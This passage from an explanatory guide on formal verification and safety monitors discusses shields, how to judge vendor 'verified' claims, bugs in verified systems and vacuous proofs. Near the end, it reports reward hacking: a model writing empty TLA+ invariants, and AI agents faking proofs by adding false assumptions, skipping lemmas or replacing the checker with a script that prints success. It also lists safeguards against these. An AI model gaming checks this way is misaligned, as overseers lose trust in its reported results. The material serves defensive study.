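For the car, the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and a state is recoverable if the gap satisfies the earlier formula. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second:

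1. The car would travel 1.01 metres and the pedestrian up to 0.2 metres, so the gap could shrink to 13.79 metres.
2. The car would then be moving at 10.2 m/s and would need a gap of more than 14.48 metres.
3. The next state might not be recoverable, so the monitor rejects the action and the car brakes. This is safe because braking now requires only 14 metres.

If the gap had been 16 metres, at least 14.79 would have remained and the monitor would have allowed the acceleration.

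The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the car and its environment. The figures below are for a car travelling at 10 m/s.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The car can brake at 5 m/s² | On ice it may need 70 metres, but the monitor still waits until the gap is close to 14 |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | Someone running towards the car at 5 m/s raises the necessary gap to 20 metres |
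| The fallback acts immediately | A delay of half a second adds 6 metres |
| The car detects every pedestrian and measures the gap correctly | The monitor may see an empty road and never brake |

The engineer could assume that the road is always icy, but a gap of 14 metres would then limit the car to about 13 km/h. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the assumptions still hold and, when they fail, switching to a backup that relies on weaker ones. For instance, the car could slow down when the temperature approaches freezing. The warning must come early, because a car that detects ice only when it brakes may already be too close to stop.

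The guarantee depends on the world model being right, so it makes sense to monitor for signs that the model is wrong. The critic who objected to the broad claims also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but that would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

Detection is the hardest assumption to justify, because the monitor may rely on a neural network to find pedestrians. A second kind of sensor can help. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors in one case out of 10,000, the combined failure rate is at least 100 times higher.

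The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A car can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. An AI agent cannot take back a confidential file it has emailed, so a shield has to check the email before the agent sends it. To avoid deceiving someone, the agent could always stop replying, but nobody can define which conversations are still recoverable, so the monitor would have no exact condition to check.

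## Judging a claim that a system has been verified

Suppose a vendor tells a customer that its agent platform is formally verified. The customer may never see the proof and may have nobody who could read it. Six questions are usually enough to judge such a claim. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. **What exactly is the property?** Ask for the statement that the tool checked, not a summary. IronFleet's replication library carries out each client request only once, even if the network delivers it twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of the property did not include this rule. The sign of such a gap is that an engineer can remove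 a feature that users rely on without making the proof fail.

2. **What did the tool read?** Verdi's proof covers its replication protocol but not the code that saves a server's state to disk. That code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. The sign is that the product contains important files that the tool never reads. If the tool read only a design model, ask how the team checks that the code still follows it.

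3. **What were the bounds?** Model checking missed the fault in MongoDB's transactions because the fault needed two routers and the configuration had one. Be suspicious of any configuration that allows only one of something that could interact with another of its kind.

4. **What does the proof assume?** Chapar, a verified key-value store, uses algorithms that assume a reliable network. But its servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat messages, and a repeated message could replace a new value with an old one. The sign is that the real component does not guarantee what the proof assumes. Assumptions can also be inside the proof, so ask for a list of stubs, axioms and `assume` statements. In Antoneac and colleagues' first, handwritten proof about a linked list, one unproved lemma stated that deleting an item makes the list one item shorter.

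5. **What else has to be right?** IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary and then a line about the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. It then accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. This could easily happen, because IronFleet came with a prover that could not start. The sign is that a deliberately false statement passes.

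6. **Does the proof run again when the code changes?** Any earlier proof about s2n-quic's packet numbers would have stopped applying when a programmer removed the cap on them. The sign is that the latest code is newer than the last successful check. Delmas and colleagues list eight projects that run Kani on every code change, taking between less than a minute and 69 minutes, so running time is often a poor excuse.

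### Where verified systems still fail

The faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar come from Fonseca and colleagues' 2017 study, which found 16 bugs in the three systems.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | Verdi expected one network read to return a whole request, and crashed when it returned only part |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion in a Chapar example repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it could never fail |
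| Verification tools | 3 | If a user interrupted the prover, Dafny reported no errors |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had none of these 11.

The researchers searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol bugs, and found none. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 in a single year. The researchers explain the difference by noting that a proved component can violate its property only if its code contains a bug that is hidden by a gap in the specification or a fault in the tools.

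The study is good evidence that the proofs prevented protocol bugs, but it does not show that the proved parts were perfect. It covered only three research prototypes. The unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, so the bug counts are not directly comparable.

A correct proof can also leave out something important. One of the 11 bugs was in code that a tool had generated from a verified Verdi function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leader. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

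The components where the researchers found bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. A customer with limited time should therefore ask how the vendor tests the code around the proof. The researchers' test kit, which uses techniques such as repeating network messages and making disk operations fail, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs that pass because they are empty

A vacuous proof succeeds because its assumptions are impossible or its property is empty. This Kani harness has an impossible assumption:

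```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_within_limit() {
    let spent: u32 = kani::any();
    let cost: u32 = kani::any();
    let limit: u32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(false);
    assert!(within_limit(spent, cost, limit));
}
```

The assertion requires the gate to allow every payment, however large, yet Kani reports success. Kani checks the assertion only in runs where the assumption is true, and there are no such runs, so it finds no counterexample.

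An engineer is more likely to cause this by accident. One line might assume that `spent` is above `limit`, while a helper function written by someone else assumes that it is not. Kani then marks the assertion as "unreachable", which is easy to miss when the overall result is a success.

In TLA+, the property itself can be empty:

```
AtMostOneRun == TRUE
```

TLC checks this invariant in every state and finds no violation, even in the faulty gate that pays twice. The invariant's name makes the result look meaningful, so a reviewer has to read its definition.

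In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write TLA+ specifications, using TLC's verdict as the reward. They warn that a model could earn this reward on every task by writing `TypeOK == TRUE`. This would be reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended work.

To keep empty invariants from passing, the researchers alter each invariant slightly and run TLC again. Suppose a counter runs from 0 to N, and the invariant says its value stays in that range. If they raise the invariant's lower limit to 1, TLC should report a violation, because the counter starts at 0. An invariant that says only `TRUE` has no limit to tighten, so it can't produce such a violation. Nine of the final model's 30 specifications passed TLC, and all nine also passed this test. A version trained by a different method produced seven specifications that passed TLC, but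 one turned out to be empty.

However, some of their alterations prove little. For example, replacing "equals" with "does not equal" turns the empty invariant `count = count` into `count # count`. TLC rejects this immediately, so the empty invariant would pass the test. An alteration is informative only if it makes the invariant slightly stricter.

Empty results are common even when nobody writes `TRUE`. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 specifications that were written by three leading AI models from 2025 and had passed TLC. Only 12 tested any real behaviour. In nine others, the system never left its initial state, and the remaining nine checked only a type invariant, such as that a counter is a whole number.

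### Testing the proof itself

A reviewer can ask for three tests that expose many weak proofs.

**Show that the interesting cases are possible.** Kani's `cover` command asks whether any run allowed by the harness can meet a condition. According to Kani's *Cover statement*, its purpose is to reveal assumptions that are too strict. An engineer could add two lines to the end of the original spending-limit harness, which stores the function's answer in `allowed`:

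```rust
    kani::cover!(allowed);
    kani::cover!(!allowed);
```

Kani should find a payment that the function allows and one that it refuses. If it reports either one as "unsatisfiable" or "unreachable", the harness may exclude cases that matter.

Kani (2023) gives an example in which a function must generate a list of five numbers. In every unbroken stretch of the list, the last number must be at least the sum of those before it. The harness checks this rule on an arbitrary stretch, and all the checks pass. But a `cover` line shows that the stretch can never be the whole list. An off-by-one error excludes the list's last number from every stretch the harness checks.

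Another `cover` line revealed that the first attempted repair had made it impossible to pick an empty stretch. An engineer should therefore keep the `cover` lines in the harness after fixing the problem.

**Verification should fail when the code is deliberately broken.** In the same example, the engineer replaces the function's output with 5, 8, 20, 57, 70. This list breaks the rule because 20 and 57 add up to more than 70, but the faulty harness accepts it, while the repaired one rejects it. OpenClaw's deliberately faulty design models serve the same purpose.

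Choosing the fault carefully helps. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the proof still passes. In one IronFleet function, the tool needed 8,015 attempts on average to remove the duplicate check without making the proof fail. A person who knows which feature matters can target it directly.

Some tools automate part of this work. Dafny (2023) describes one setting that warns about contradictory assumptions and another that warns about assumptions the proof never used. For example, if a proof about binary search never uses the assumption that the list is sorted, the property it proves is probably too weak. Tomb and Joshi, in *Static coverage in deductive software verification*, look for parts of a program that could change arbitrarily without making the proof fail.

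A **round-trip check** tests whether encoding a value and then decoding it returns the original. The engineer can state this property without repeating the details of either function, and so is less likely to copy a mistake from the code. Kani exposed the sign error in Hifitime by checking the conversion of a duration to nanoseconds and back.

A round-trip check can miss errors that cancel out. If the encryption and decryption functions both returned their input unchanged, the check would pass, so the engineer needs to verify at least one other property.

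### When an AI agent wrote the proof

An AI agent that earns credit for a successful proof may try to get the success message without proving anything. Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of cheating in their agents' attempts at TLA+ proofs and built a safeguard against each.

| Cheating | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Adding a false assumption | The specification and the statement to be proved are read-only, and the agent cannot add assumptions or axioms |
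| Relying on a lemma whose proof the agent had left out | A program traces every lemma that the result depends on and requires a proof of each |
| Replacing the proof checker with a script that reports success | The final check runs in a clean environment with the original tools, and takes only the proof file from the agent |

The unproved lemma is the hardest of these to notice. A checker may examine each theorem separately and accept the main one because it follows from the lemma, even though the lemma is unproved. A reviewer who sees a success message for the main theorem should therefore also ask for the results for all the lemmas.

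None of these safeguards shows that the property is worth proving, so a person, ideally one who did not write the specification, still has to read its statement. It also makes sense to ask who ran the final check and on which machine.

### Rewriting a vague claim

"Our agent platform is formally verified" fails at the first question, because it contains no property. If the vendor had done the work on the approval gate, it could instead write:

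> We proved with TLAPS that in the design `Gate.tla`, one approval never leads to more than one payment, for any number of workers and whatever the AI agent requests. We proved with Kani that in release 3.2 of the gate, the Rust function `within_limit` never panics and returns true exactly when the payment fits within the limit, for all 32-bit amounts. We compare logs from our tests with the design, but we have not proved that the workers' code follows it. We assume that a worker checks an approval, marks it as used and pays in one indivisible step, and that the agent has no other way to pay. We also assume that the verification tools, the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. The proofs do not cover whether an invoice is genuine. On every code change, our build server reruns both proofs and checks that a faulty version of each fails. We publish the files, the tool versions and the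 commands.

A customer can test this claim by rerunning the commands, looking for a bank password in the agent's settings, and asking what happens if a worker crashes halfway through a payment.
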